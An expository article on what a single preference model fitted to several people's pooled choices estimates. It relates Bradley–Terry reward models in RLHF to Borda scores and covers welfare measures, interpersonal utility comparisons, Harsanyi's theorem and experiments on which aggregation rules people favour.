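# Learning one aggregate preference model from the pooled preferences of several agents

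## Fitting one preference model to several people's choices

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that estimates what people prefer from the choices they make. Psychologists used its models to study how people tell similar sensations apart, economists used them to predict how commuters travel, and AI companies now use them to train chatbots. The choices often come from many people. The analyst fits a single model to all the choices, gets a score for each option, and interprets the scores as what the group wants. This interpretation is sometimes sound, but when people want different things, fitting the model also determines how much each person's wishes count, usually by a rule that nobody chose.

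An agent is a person or other holder of preferences whose choices are in the data. Pooled data is a single training set of comparisons from several agents, and anonymous data is pooled data with no record of which agent made which comparison. A joint model is a preference model fitted to pooled data and used for the whole group. An individual model is fitted to one agent's data alone.

### From choices to scores

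The data are usually pairwise comparisons, in which an agent sees two options and picks one. These choices are assumed to reflect a preference order. In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) define a strict preference by two properties: an agent who prefers x to y does not also prefer y to x, and if x is no better than z and z is no better than y, then x is no better than y. When the set of options is finite, any such preference has a utility function, which gives each option a number so that the agent prefers x to y exactly when x has the higher number. In their running example, Alice compares 19 pairs of room temperatures, and the task is to recover her utility as a function of temperature.

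The utility curve is only ordinal. Applying any increasing function to it leaves every choice the same, so utilities of 3 and 1 describe the same preference as 300 and 1. This is harmless for one person but becomes a problem when we add up the utilities of several people.

Real agents also waver, choosing x today and y tomorrow. The standard remedy is to add random noise to each option's utility. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out, if the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the result is the Bradley–Terry model:

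P(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here P(a ≻ b) is the chance of choosing a over b, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The score gap is the logarithm of the odds of choosing a over b. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so only the gaps matter. A gap measures how reliably choices favor one option, not necessarily how much anyone cares.

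To find the scores, analysts use maximum likelihood: they look for the scores under which the observed comparisons would have been most probable. This amounts to minimising a loss, summed over all comparisons in the data:

L(r) = Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

A comparison that the model predicts correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the loss, while one it gets badly wrong adds roughly the difference between the two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

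The fitting procedure also needs a model class, the set of preference orders or scoring functions it may choose from. The most permissive Bradley–Terry version gives every option its own free score. Other versions compute the score from the option's attributes, with a weighted sum or a neural network. Some classes have no scores. Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, fit lexicographic orders, which compare options on the most important attribute first and use later attributes only to break ties. They search for the list that agrees with as many training comparisons as possible. Such a class can be quite narrow. Two yes-or-no attributes make four possible options, and only eight of the 24 ways to rank them without ties are lexicographic.

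Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no Bradley–Terry model matches the data, the fit is the closest model in the class. The closest model has the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual choice probabilities, with more weight on pairs that the data compare more often. Pooling can create such a mismatch even when each agent has a consistent ranking. Suppose three agents rank three options as abc, bca and cab, and each agent compares every pair once. Two of the three choose a over b, two choose b over c, and two choose c over a. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, so the best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts a 50% chance of choosing either option in each pair.

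### Reward models for chatbots

Joint models matter a good deal in practice because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models, uses them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of responses and fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response to a prompt a single score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score, trained with the loss above. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the instruction-following model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

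The last step includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses the ideal optimum, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favours higher scores. A large β can turn a small score gap into a very large change in behaviour.

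### Two votes against one

Take the smallest case with any disagreement in it. Ann, Bob and Carla each compare two responses, a and b. Ann and Bob choose a, and Carla chooses b. Write d for the score of a minus the score of b. The pooled loss is

L(d) = 2 log(1 + e^(−d)) + log(1 + e^d)

and it is lowest where σ(d) = 2/3, which gives d = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The joint model ranks a above b and predicts that a wins two comparisons in three. If developers train a chatbot on this score with β = 1, the odds of a against b double. With β = 5 they rise 32-fold.

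The number 0.69 measures how the group split, not how strongly anyone in it holds a preference. Ann's choice alone has no finite best fit, because widening the gap always makes her choice more probable. Carla's vote keeps the pooled estimate finite.

Suppose that utilities can be measured on a common scale, and that the utility of a minus that of b is +1 for Ann, +1 for Bob and −10 for Carla. The sum is −8, so b is better by the utilitarian measure, which ranks options by total or average utility. If Carla's difference is −0.1 instead, the sum is +1.9 and a is better. The three recorded choices are the same in both cases, and so is the fitted 0.69. If utilities have no common scale, the −10 is meaningless, but the joint score also can't be read as average utility, because there is no average to estimate.

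If the three answer the same question many times, each with Bradley–Terry noise around the utilities just given, Ann and Bob each choose a 73% of the time and Carla almost never does. Pooled together, a wins 48.7% of the comparisons, so d is about −0.05. The sign now agrees with the utilitarian verdict, but the size is far from the true average of −2.67. If Carla's stake were −5, d would hardly change, because she would still choose b nearly every time.

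### Noise or real differences

Carla's answer may be a mistake or a noisier judgment of the same truth. In that case response a really is better, and the joint model is an ordinary estimate that improves with more votes. But Carla may instead want something different from Ann and Bob. Then the joint model is a compromise between people, and no number of extra votes will make response a better for her.

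Standard RLHF takes the first reading. As Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, its methods assume a single true reward function that human judgements reflect with some noise. When the feedback comes from diverse people, fitting the model aggregates their preferences in an opaque way. Some developers also replace the annotators' answers with the majority label before fitting, which would remove Carla's vote from the data. Halpern and colleagues describe this practice as common in prominent systems.

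Some models treat disagreement as noise but let the amount of noise vary between agents. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes a baseline in which agent u chooses i over j with probability σ(γ_u(s_i − s_j)), where all agents share the scores s and γ_u measures agent u's reliability. This works well for catching careless annotators. But the model has only one set of scores, so an agent who consistently holds a minority view fits it badly and tends to look unreliable.

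Anonymous data cannot settle which reading is right. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a 50–50 split on a question is equally compatible with a population where everyone chooses a or b at random with equal probability, one where half the people always choose a and half always choose b, and one where nobody has a preference but the form requires an answer. Collecting more anonymous answers only makes the estimate of the 50% more precise.

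Asking the same person twice does help. Let τ be the variance, across agents, of each agent's average answer, with a choice of a coded as +1 and a choice of b as −1. Saravanan and colleagues show that τ is twice the difference between the rate at which two different people disagree and the rate at which two answers from one person disagree. If two-thirds of a population always choose a and one-third always choose b, two random people disagree 4/9 of the time and nobody changes their answer, so τ is 8/9. If instead everybody chooses a with probability 2/3, both rates are 4/9 and τ is zero. Detecting people with no preference also requires adding an option to abstain to the form.

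The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their settled views. Somebody who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are. A stable difference between annotators can also come from one of them misreading the instructions the same way every time, rather than from a difference in values. The bigger obstacle is that few datasets allow the check. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for datasets in which different kinds of annotators had judged the same items, and found that HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset, has aggregated scores and no annotator identities.

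### Four tasks that look alike

Fitting one model to several people's choices combines their preferences through the loss function, which implicitly applies a voting rule. If the model can assign each response any score and has unlimited data, it ranks responses by their Borda score, the average win rate against the alternatives.

An analyst who knows which agent made which choice can fit individual models and combine them afterwards. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, separates these two stages, treating the modelling of one decision maker as a different problem from merging the wishes of several, such as a family planning a holiday. This separation makes the combining rule explicit. For Ann, Bob and Carla, a majority vote picks a, while a sum of their utilities picks b. However, summing the fitted scores is a poor substitute for summing utilities, because an agent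 who answers very consistently gets widely spaced scores even when little is at stake for them.

Learning a distribution of preferences means estimating how many agents hold which views, without combining them into a group ranking. A typical tool is a mixture model, which assumes a few types of agent and estimates each type's scores and share of the population. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that binary comparisons cannot identify the hidden types and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. For example, suppose the data are anonymous, and half the agents rank three options abc while half rank them cba. Every pair then splits 50–50, but the same happens if all six possible rankings are equally common. Full rankings would distinguish the two populations.

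The remaining task is to learn a policy maker's welfare function from past decisions. One person, such as an official allocating a health budget, chooses on behalf of others, and the analyst infers how that person trades one group's gain against another's loss. An official who knew the stakes of +1, +1 and −10 and chose b gave some weight to the size of Carla's loss. Choosing a would be consistent with counting only how many people prefer each option. The analyst needs to know what each option was worth to the people affected, and the resulting model describes the official's values, which those people may not share.

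### Two meanings of accuracy

Accuracy can mean predicting each agent's choices or predicting the group's ranking, and a joint model can do well at one and badly at the other. Any joint model that names a single winner between a and b will match at most two of the three agents, or 67%, while individual models could match all three. The joint model gets the group's ranking right if the standard is majority vote and wrong if the standard is average utility with Carla at −10. Predictions of each agent's choices can be checked against held-out choices, but checking a predicted group ranking requires someone to define the correct ranking first.

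Jha shows that two groups of annotators can disagree on many individual comparisons and still rank models identically. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of the 10,461 comparisons in the MultiPref dataset, which pairs responses from six language models. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet the crowd and expert labels produced the same ranking of the six models, because the disagreements on individual comparisons largely cancelled out in the averages.

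That agreement was partly luck. When Jha resampled the data, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the resamples. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the estimated chance of a change rises to 86%, and with twenty it is close to certain. These rankings also come directly from averaged labels rather than from a fitted preference model. Jha expects the item-level disagreement to carry over into reward-model training even where the ranking is stable, because training uses the labels one comparison at a time. However, the study tested this only for language models acting as judges.

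## Welfare measures that can define the target

A welfare measure defines the correct group ranking, which an analyst can use to judge a joint model. It combines the agents' utilities for each option into one number, and the option with the highest number is the best. Different measures often rank the same options differently, and they require different information about the agents.

### The sum, the minimum and the product

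Let u₁, …, uₙ be the utilities that n agents get from an option. The utilitarian sum is u₁ + … + uₙ, which ranks options the same way as average utility when n is fixed. The egalitarian minimum is the smallest utility, so only the worst-off agent counts. Philosophers associate it with John Rawls, and developers apply it to groups when they train a model for its worst-off group of users. The Nash product, u₁ × … × uₙ, comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining and requires positive utilities.

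Suppose three agents have the following utilities for options A, B and C.

| Option | Utilities | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 1 | **19** | 1 | 81 |
| B | 6, 6, 5 | 17 | **5** | 180 |
| C | 8, 6, 4 | 18 | 4 | **192** |

The sum picks A, the minimum picks B and the product picks C. All three measures belong to one family, the weighted power means:

M(u; w, p) = (Σ wᵢ uᵢᵖ)^(1/p) for p ≠ 0, and M(u; w, 0) = Π uᵢ^(wᵢ)

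The weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. With equal weights, p = 1 gives the average and p = 0 ranks options as the Nash product does. The mean approaches the minimum as p falls towards −∞ and the maximum as p rises towards +∞. A small gain for agent i raises welfare in proportion to wᵢ uᵢ^(p−1), so a lower p gives more priority to agents with low utility. Under option A with equal weights, a small gain for the third agent raises welfare as much as the same gain for the first agent at p = 1, nine times as much at p = 0, and 81 times as much at p = −1. In the example, A wins for p above about 0.76, B wins below about −0.58, and C wins in between.

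*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) gives a principled reason to stay inside this family, crediting Kevin Roberts and Cyrus Cousins with showing that no other measures satisfy a short list of conditions. Monotonicity means that raising an agent's utility does not lower welfare. Symmetry means that swapping two agents' utilities does not change welfare. Scale invariance means that multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number does not change the ranking. The standard derivation also uses continuity and separability, the condition that agents who fare equally well under two options do not affect how those options rank. Separability and continuity imply that the measure has the form Σ f(uᵢ), and scale invariance then restricts f to powers and the logarithm. The weighted family relaxes symmetry, which requires equal weights.

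Separability is probably the easiest condition to doubt. Someone who cares about inequality between agents, as well as how each agent fares, will want the utilities of unaffected agents to matter.

### Learning the measure from a policy maker's decisions

An analyst can try to infer p and the weights from an official's past decisions instead of choosing them. Pardeshi and colleagues cite health officials who closed schools during the Covid-19 pandemic, which helped medically vulnerable people but harmed students and parents. If the utilities are known, such decisions narrow the possible values of p. For example, an official who weighs the three agents equally and chooses C from the table must have a p between −0.58 and 0.76.

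Pardeshi and colleagues prove that if the analyst knows the weights, the number of comparisons this kind of inference needs for a given accuracy grows only as log d, where d is the number of individuals. If the analyst must learn the weights too, the number grows as d log d.

The logarithm comes from a counting argument. As p varies, the official's choice between two fixed options can flip fewer than 2d times. So n pairs of options divide the range of p into at most about 2dn intervals, and within each interval the official's choices on all n pairs stay the same. The family can therefore produce at most about 2dn patterns of choices, far fewer than the 2ⁿ conceivable ones once n is well above log d. The VC dimension, which is the largest number of pairs for which a family can produce every pattern, governs how much data learning requires. For 18 individuals, the proved upper bounds on the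 VC dimension are about 10 with known weights and about 608 with unknown weights.

If the official's recorded choice is wrong with a known probability ρ, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 4 at a 25% error rate and 25 at a 40% error rate. Pardeshi and colleagues also analyse an official who errs more often when two options are close in welfare. This official chooses u over v with probability σ(τ(log M(u) − log M(v))), where τ measures how reliable the official is. This is a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are the logarithms of welfare.

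They tested their algorithm on utility functions that earlier researchers had estimated for 18 people involved in a US food-donation service, including donors, volunteers and staff. The options were hundreds of organisations that might receive a donation. They simulated the decisions, using a p and weights they chose. Given numerical welfare values generated with p = 2.72, the algorithm recovered p closely, and did better with more data and less noise. Given only comparisons generated with p = −1.62, its estimates of p varied more, possibly because changing a negative p has little effect on the predicted choices. The experiment shows that the method can find a measure of the assumed form, but it didn't test whether real officials follow one.

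The method also takes the agents' utilities as given, including their scale. If one agent's utilities are recorded k times too large, an algorithm that learns the weights can cancel the error by changing that agent's weight, because w(ku)ᵖ = (wkᵖ)uᵖ. This doesn't make its predictions worse. A low learned weight may therefore mean that the official cares less about this agent, or only that the agent's utilities were recorded in small units.

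### Comparing one agent's utility with another's

Tripling the third agent's utilities while keeping the other two agents' the same gives A (9, 9, 3), B (6, 6, 15) and C (8, 6, 12). The sums are now 21, 27 and 26, so B has the highest sum instead of A. Every product triples, so C still has the highest product. B and C now tie for the highest minimum, at 6.

The third agent still prefers B to C and C to A. Gambles don't reveal which scale is right, because on either scale the agent is indifferent between C for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of B and a 25% chance of A. Noisy choices don't reveal it either, because their probabilities depend on the size of a utility gap relative to the noise, and tripling both leaves every probability the same. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the general point that a theory that starts from choices does not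 assume access to information about the intensity of preferences.

The missing information is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement about how one agent's utility relates to another's. Using the sum requires comparing gains and losses, such as whether the third agent gains more from moving from A to B than the other two lose in total. Using the minimum requires comparing utility levels to determine who is worst off.

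The Nash product needs neither, but it needs a meaningful zero for each agent. Adding 4 to each of the third agent's original utilities changes the products to 405 for A, 324 for B and 384 for C, so A wins. The ranking by sum would not change. In bargaining, the natural zero is what each party gets if the talks fail, but the right zero for a chatbot response is much less clear.

Some economists, most famously Lionel Robbins in the 1930s, rejected interpersonal comparisons of utility as impossible or meaningless. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness as a common unit. If the smallest difference each person can notice counts the same, utilities can be compared by counting these differences. This requires measuring sensations rather than choices, and a barely noticeable change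 may not matter equally to everyone.

Rough comparisons may be enough, though. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (Pivato, 2011) ranks one policy above another when it has the larger total utility for every set of utilities compatible with the comparisons people can make. Suppose the third agent's utilities should be k times the numbers in the table. The sum then picks A if k is below 4/3, C if k is between 4/3 and 2, and B if k is above 2. An analyst who knows only that k lies between 2.5 and 4 can safely choose B. If k could be anywhere between 1 and 3, the sum doesn't determine which option to choose.

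Analysts without such evidence often normalise, rescaling each agent's utilities by a common formula before adding them. All the formulas below cancel the tripling of the third agent's utilities, but each produces a different winner.

| Normalisation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1 | **2.00** | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| Each agent's utilities are divided by that agent's highest | 2.20 | 2.33 | **2.36** |
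| Each agent's utilities are divided by that agent's total | 0.92 | **1.05** | 1.03 |

The 0-to-1 version, which economists call relative utilitarianism, assumes every agent has the same amount at stake between their best and worst options. With only two options, it reduces to a majority vote. Ann and Bob would outvote Carla, even though she stood to lose 10 and they stood to gain 1 each.

The winner can also depend on options that no one will choose. Consider an option D with utilities (0, 0, 5), which is worse than B for two agents and no better for the third. With D included, the totals under the 0-to-1 normalisation are 2.00 for A, 2.33 for B, 2.31 for C and 1.00 for D. B now wins because D widens the first two agents' utility ranges, which shrinks their normalised losses from moving from A to B.

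### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi tried to show that reasonable people should accept the sum. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived it from assumptions about risk. His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to options. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its premises:

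1. The group's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory.
2. Each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory.
3. If every individual finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If someone also finds it strictly better, the group does too. (This is the Pareto principle applied to lotteries.)

Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, a lottery that is better than another stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery. A ranking that satisfies the theory's axioms orders lotteries by the expected value of a utility function, which economists call a von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

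By the theorem, the group's utility must be a weighted sum, a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b, with positive weights. The Pareto principle implies that the group is indifferent between lotteries that give every individual the same expected utility, so the group's utility can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages those lists, and by expected utility theory it also averages the group's utility. A function that always preserves averages in this way is linear. The strict part of the Pareto principle makes the weights positive.

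An example shows what the theorem rules out. Two agents can receive sure utilities of (4, 4) or a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9). Both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 5. A planner who maximises the expected value of the minimum utility scores the toss at 1 and the sure option at 4, and so overrides both agents. The planner could instead maximise the minimum of the expected utilities, which is 5 for the toss and 4 for the sure option. This respects the agents' preferences but violates independence, because it scores the toss above both of its possible outcomes. The same choice arises with the Nash product.

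*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a decision maker who violates the Pareto principle only slightly must still use something close to a weighted sum.

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) argues against requiring the group's ranking to satisfy independence. Suppose two people have equal claims to an indivisible good, and the group is indifferent about who gets it. Independence implies that the group is also indifferent between tossing a coin and handing the good to one of them. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. Harsanyi replied that society needs to be at least as rational as its members. Another reply is to count unfair treatment as part of the outcome, so that losing a fair toss differs from being passed over. This preserves independence, but the agents' utilities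 must then cover both what the group chose and how it chose, and ordinary comparisons between options don't record the latter.

The Pareto premise is also open to doubt. People may all favour a gamble only because they disagree about who will win it. Greaves describes an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that we should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but questioned whether the utilities it sums measure well-being. VNM utilities describe choices among lotteries, while classical utilitarians wanted to sum well-being. Suppose each person's VNM utility is the square root of that person's well-being. Under the theorem, the group then maximises the sum of the square roots, which ranks sure options like a power mean of well-being with p = 1/2. Unlike the classical sum, this gives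 priority to the worse off. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, also argued that the group's welfare looks linear only because the theorist has represented preferences with VNM utilities, and that any increasing transformation of those utilities would represent the preferences equally well.

Harsanyi thought Sen was merely refusing to call a utilitarian formula utilitarian. Greaves defends Harsanyi more carefully. Before decision theory, people could say that one life was better for someone than another, but their concept of well-being may not have determined whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi gave the vague word "well-being" a precise meaning rather than confusing VNM utility with some independent quantity, and the dispute is mostly about semantics.

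Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer with a further theorem in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They assume that a classical utilitarian, who ranks sure outcomes by the sum of well-being, can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. The sum of well-being and a weighted sum of VNM utilities then rank sure outcomes identically. Under mild conditions on continuity and on the diversity of preferences, this is possible only if each person's well-being is a VNM utility. Any other observer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises must then maximise a weighted sum of well-being.

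The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the ranking can be extended to lotteries. In the square-root example no such extension exists, so a critic who believes that well-being and VNM utility differ in that way will reject the assumption. Fleurbaey and Mongin think this would be an odd position for a utilitarian. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) replied to an earlier defence of Harsanyi that drew on measurement theory. He conceded that he and Sen had ignored a relevant feature of expected utility theory, but he did not accept that it settled the matter.

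If all these replies succeed, Harsanyi's argument supports weighted averages, which are also the only measures that comparison data can support, but it still does not determine the weights. Tripling the third agent's utilities has the same effect as tripling that agent's weight, so an observer who picks A and an observer who picks B can both satisfy every premise.

### Targets that need only rankings

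An analyst can avoid interpersonal comparisons by defining the target from the agents' rankings. A majority winner beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. In the example, the first two agents prefer A to both alternatives, so A wins each vote two to one. A also has the highest Borda score, with an average win rate of 67%, compared with about 42% each for B and C, counting the second agent's indifference between B and C as half a win for each.

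Tripling an agent's utilities cannot affect these results, and neither can any other change in the intensity of its preferences. A would still win if it gave the third agent a utility of 0.001, or if B gave that agent a million. This insensitivity is an advantage if the utilities are meaningless numbers, but a serious defect if they measure real harm.

With rankings, majority preferences can also form a cycle, as they did with abc, bca and cab, leaving no majority winner. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that changing the voting rule cannot remove every problem of this kind. With three or more options, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking can respect unanimous preferences, avoid having a dictator, and rank each pair of options using only the agents' preferences about that pair. Sen later proved that replacing the rankings with VNM utilities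 does not help if the rule makes no comparisons between people.

### Which rule people favour

Defenders of a welfare measure often appeal to intuitions about a few chosen cases, and some researchers have tested those intuitions on larger groups of people. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked online participants in the US to imagine managing a hotel and choosing one drink to serve to two guests. Each participant saw 20 tables giving both guests' enjoyment of four drinks. In one table the drinks were worth 3 and 4, 5 and 8, 4 and 11, or 2 and 12 to the two guests. The drink worth 5 and 8 has the highest minimum, and the drink worth 4 and 11 has the highest sum.

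The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to the minimum, sum, maximum and equality of the two utilities. In the basic version, with 36 participants, the minimum best described 83% of them and the sum 3%. When a robot served the drinks, the minimum still best described between 63% and 83% of participants. Weights fitted to half the participants in the basic version predicted 73% of the other half's choices on new tables, compared with 25% for random guessing.

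Participants became less egalitarian when they were told to imagine being one of the guests without knowing which. Maximising the minimum utility best described the choices of 48% of these 33 people, maximising the highest single utility 27%, and maximising the sum 18%. This setting resembles a second argument of Harsanyi's, in which a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone would maximise average utility. Rawls argued that people who did not know their own position would maximise the minimum. The results do not clearly favour either view, and participants did not stand to gain or lose by their choices.

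People also considered more than one decision at a time. In a version with two drinks served in a row, the minimum described 87% of the 24 participants when the researchers summed each guest's enjoyment over both drinks. When the researchers treated each choice separately, it described only 58% on the first drink and 46% on the second. Participants apparently accepted an unequal first drink if the next one made up for it.

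Gates and colleagues did not include the Nash product among their rules. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested it against the sum. US participants chose which of three health proposals was the best compromise between three equally large groups. Each proposal gave each group a benefit of 1, 51 or 101 units, measured in shorter waiting times, shorter travel times, lower costs or longer lives. In a typical conflict between the two measures, one proposal gives the groups (1, 101, 101) and another gives them (51, 51, 51). The unequal proposal has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

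When the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only numbers chose the product rule's proposal in 116 of 216 answers (54%) and the sum rule's in 37 (17%). Charts raised the product rule's share to between 67% and 76%, even when the chart displayed the sum as an area. The version without charts is weaker evidence, because when the rules agreed, its participants chose the proposal favoured by both only 42% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

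Moore and colleagues also found that participants preferred the options that maximize the product to those that maximize the minimum when the two differed. This is hard to reconcile with the hotel experiment, but the tasks differed. In one, participants were asked which drink to serve two guests, and in the other they were asked for a "best compromise" among three groups, a phrase that may itself discourage extreme proposals. The evidence is clearer in both studies that people do not simply add up utilities. However, both gave participants numbers on a common scale with an obvious zero, so they provide little evidence about what people would want when nobody knows how to compare the agents.

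How often the choice of rule matters depends on the options. When Moore and colleagues drew each group's benefits at random from the range 1 to 101, the sum and the product gave different results in 17% of scenarios. The two rules differed much less often in existing datasets. They did so in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5%) from Value Kaleidoscope, a project on weighing the values that bear on everyday dilemmas, and in 0.7% of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare.

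If agents have views about the rule, a designer could collect those views along with their other preferences. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) studies people who dislike inequality. Each agent's value for an allocation is their own utility, minus α times the average amount by which others are ahead of them, minus β times the average amount by which they are ahead of others. The designer then maximises the sum of these values.

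In the opening example, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 for everyone, this measure gives 16.6 for A, 16.7 for B and 16.8 for C, so the choice moves from A to C and the ordinary sum of utilities falls from 19 to 18. For dividing goods among agents, Shirali and colleagues prove that the relative loss in the ordinary sum grows at most linearly with the strength of inequality aversion, however many agents there are. A single agent can lose much more, by a factor that grows with the size of the group. The designer still has to decide how to combine the agents' views about fairness, and Shirali and colleagues add them up.

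## What a pooled Bradley–Terry model estimates

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by Borda score, which is each option's average win rate against the alternatives.

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

The proof assumes that each option has its own free score, that the data contain every pair equally often, and that there are enough comparisons for the win rates to have settled. (Models that compute scores from a few attributes can behave worse.) Write p(a, b) for the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins. Each win for a in the data is a reason to raise r(a), and each defeat is a reason to lower it. At the best fit these pressures cancel for every option. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) to zero gives

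Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b), with both sums over all options b other than a

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for *a* if *a* meets each other option once, and the right side is the number *a* averages in the data. So the model must match every option's total, but its predictions for individual pairs can be wrong.

Now add a half to both sides, as if a also met itself and drew. Since σ(0) = 1/2, the left side becomes F(r(a)), where

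F(t) = Σ σ(t − r(b)), summed over all options b, including a

This function is the same for every option, and it increases with t. An option with more observed wins therefore has a higher score, and options with equally many wins have equal scores. Dividing the wins by the number of alternatives gives the Borda score, so the Bradley–Terry and Borda scores rank the options identically.

When everyone prefers one option to all the others, its best-fitting score is infinite. Analysts can avoid this by adding a penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(a)², to the loss. The penalty adds a multiple of r(a) to the left side of the condition. The left side still increases with r(a), so the model still ranks options by Borda score.

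The argument holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false, and regardless of why the comparisons conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood, or instructions. The fit averages over every kind of hidden context in the same way.

Parts of the result are older. Siththaranjan and colleagues credit Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal with relating preference learning to the Borda count in 2014, in a setting without hidden context. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) credit Noothigattu and colleagues with showing in 2020 that the fitted ranking can contradict the pairwise majorities. The 2020 counterexample relied on comparing some pairs more often than others.

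### Five voters and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) gives an example with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. Two voters rank red first, then green, then blue. Three voters rank blue first, then red, then green. If each voter compares every pair once, red beats green 5–0, blue beats red 3–2 and blue beats green 3–2. Red has 7 wins, blue has 6 and green has 2, so the pooled fit puts red first, even though three of the five voters like blue best.

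Solving the equations above gives scores of 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The model then predicts the following win rates.

| Comparison | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Each prediction is off by about 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel in the totals. For example, the model predicts too few wins for red over green and too many over blue, but correctly predicts 7 wins for red overall.

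Counting positions gives the same totals. A first place is worth two wins, a second place one, and a last place none. Red gets 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 and blue gets 3 × 2 = 6. Blue scores lower because two voters put it last, while nobody puts red last.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether a language model trained with reinforcement learning would follow this ranking. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from this electorate, fitted a reward model, and used it to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour. The model learned to answer red almost every time. When they removed green from the data and repeated the training, it answered blue. They also tried an electorate in which majority preferences form a cycle and all three colours have equal Borda scores. The trained model answered green with a probability close to one, probably because a small chance difference in training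 broke the tie and reinforcement learning amplified it.

### Percentiles and ratings

When agents always choose the option they like more, an option's Borda score can also be written as its average percentile across agents, where each percentile comes from ranking all the options by one agent's utilities. An agent who gains enormously from a favourite option therefore moves the average no more than one who barely prefers it.

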